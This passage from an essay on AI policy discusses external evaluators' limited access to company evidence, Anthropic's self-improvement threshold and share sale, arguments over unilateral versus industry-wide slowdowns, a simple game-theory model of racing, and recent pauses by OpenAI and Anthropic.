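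METR could see much of it but had no power to stop anything. Zvi explains that all METR could do about redactions was disclose that they existed and whether its findings depended on them. Many of the findings did depend on them. By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions except where it noted otherwise. Readers could therefore at least tell which conclusions depended on secret evidence.

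Anthropic was selling shares when it announced that it had crossed its own threshold. Faster research can attract investors as well as worry them, so the announcement was not clearly against the company's interests and is not especially credible on that ground. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of the documents for the share sale, concludes that recursive self-improvement is the core of the company's business plan.

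### The case against slowing down

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to improve AI more slowly. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and US President Donald Trump disagreed, according to The Indian Express.

Anthropic makes the best-known argument against one company slowing down alone. According to its policy, if one company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. In the formula, a lone pause makes e smaller. If the pause averts 5% of the loss instead of half, the threshold rises from 2% to 20%. If it lets a more reckless developer take the lead, e falls below zero and no probability of harm can justify the pause.

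This is a strong argument against a long pause by one company, but it doesn't apply to a slowdown that all the leading developers join. It also suits a company that wants to continue. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic had $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Even a joint slowdown would be expensive for a company with those obligations.

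Narayanan and Kapoor object to restricting development even if everyone takes part. They think limits on who may build advanced AI would concentrate it in a few hands and leave everyone dependent on those few making no serious mistakes. They think society should instead strengthen its defences against many possible harms, using measures that would be useful whether or not fears about superintelligence are justified. Those who want a slowdown can accept most of these measures but doubt that people could put them in place quickly enough if AI began to improve much faster.

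Whether a joint slowdown would hold depends partly on how dangerous its participants think the race is. Conitzer describes a debate over whether self-improvement is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does better by going ahead whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither went ahead. Suppose two companies are deciding whether to start. If either starts, there is a probability p of a catastrophe in which each company loses 1,000. A company that starts alone also takes business worth 30 from its rival.

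If a company's rival starts, the danger exists anyway, so the company may as well start too and avoid losing the 30. If the rival holds back, starting is worth 30 − 1,000p, which is positive only if p is below 3%. Below 3%, each company is tempted to break an agreement to hold back, so somebody has to enforce it. Above 3%, neither wants to start first, and each only needs to know that the other is holding back. But if one company puts p at 1% and the other at 10%, the first will start, and the second will then have reason to follow.

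*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of an OpenAI post, describes a series of thresholds at which every developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going further. The proposal combines a tripwire with licensing. It does not specify where the first threshold would be or how a developer would pass the check, and those details would determine how much the proposal would slow developers down.

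Both companies have also paused some of their work without waiting for such an agreement. OpenAI paused some of its training in August. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. These decisions suggest that a company can withstand a limited pause on its own. But a pause in releases doesn't by itself slow a self-improvement loop, because the company can still use its unreleased models to build the next ones.
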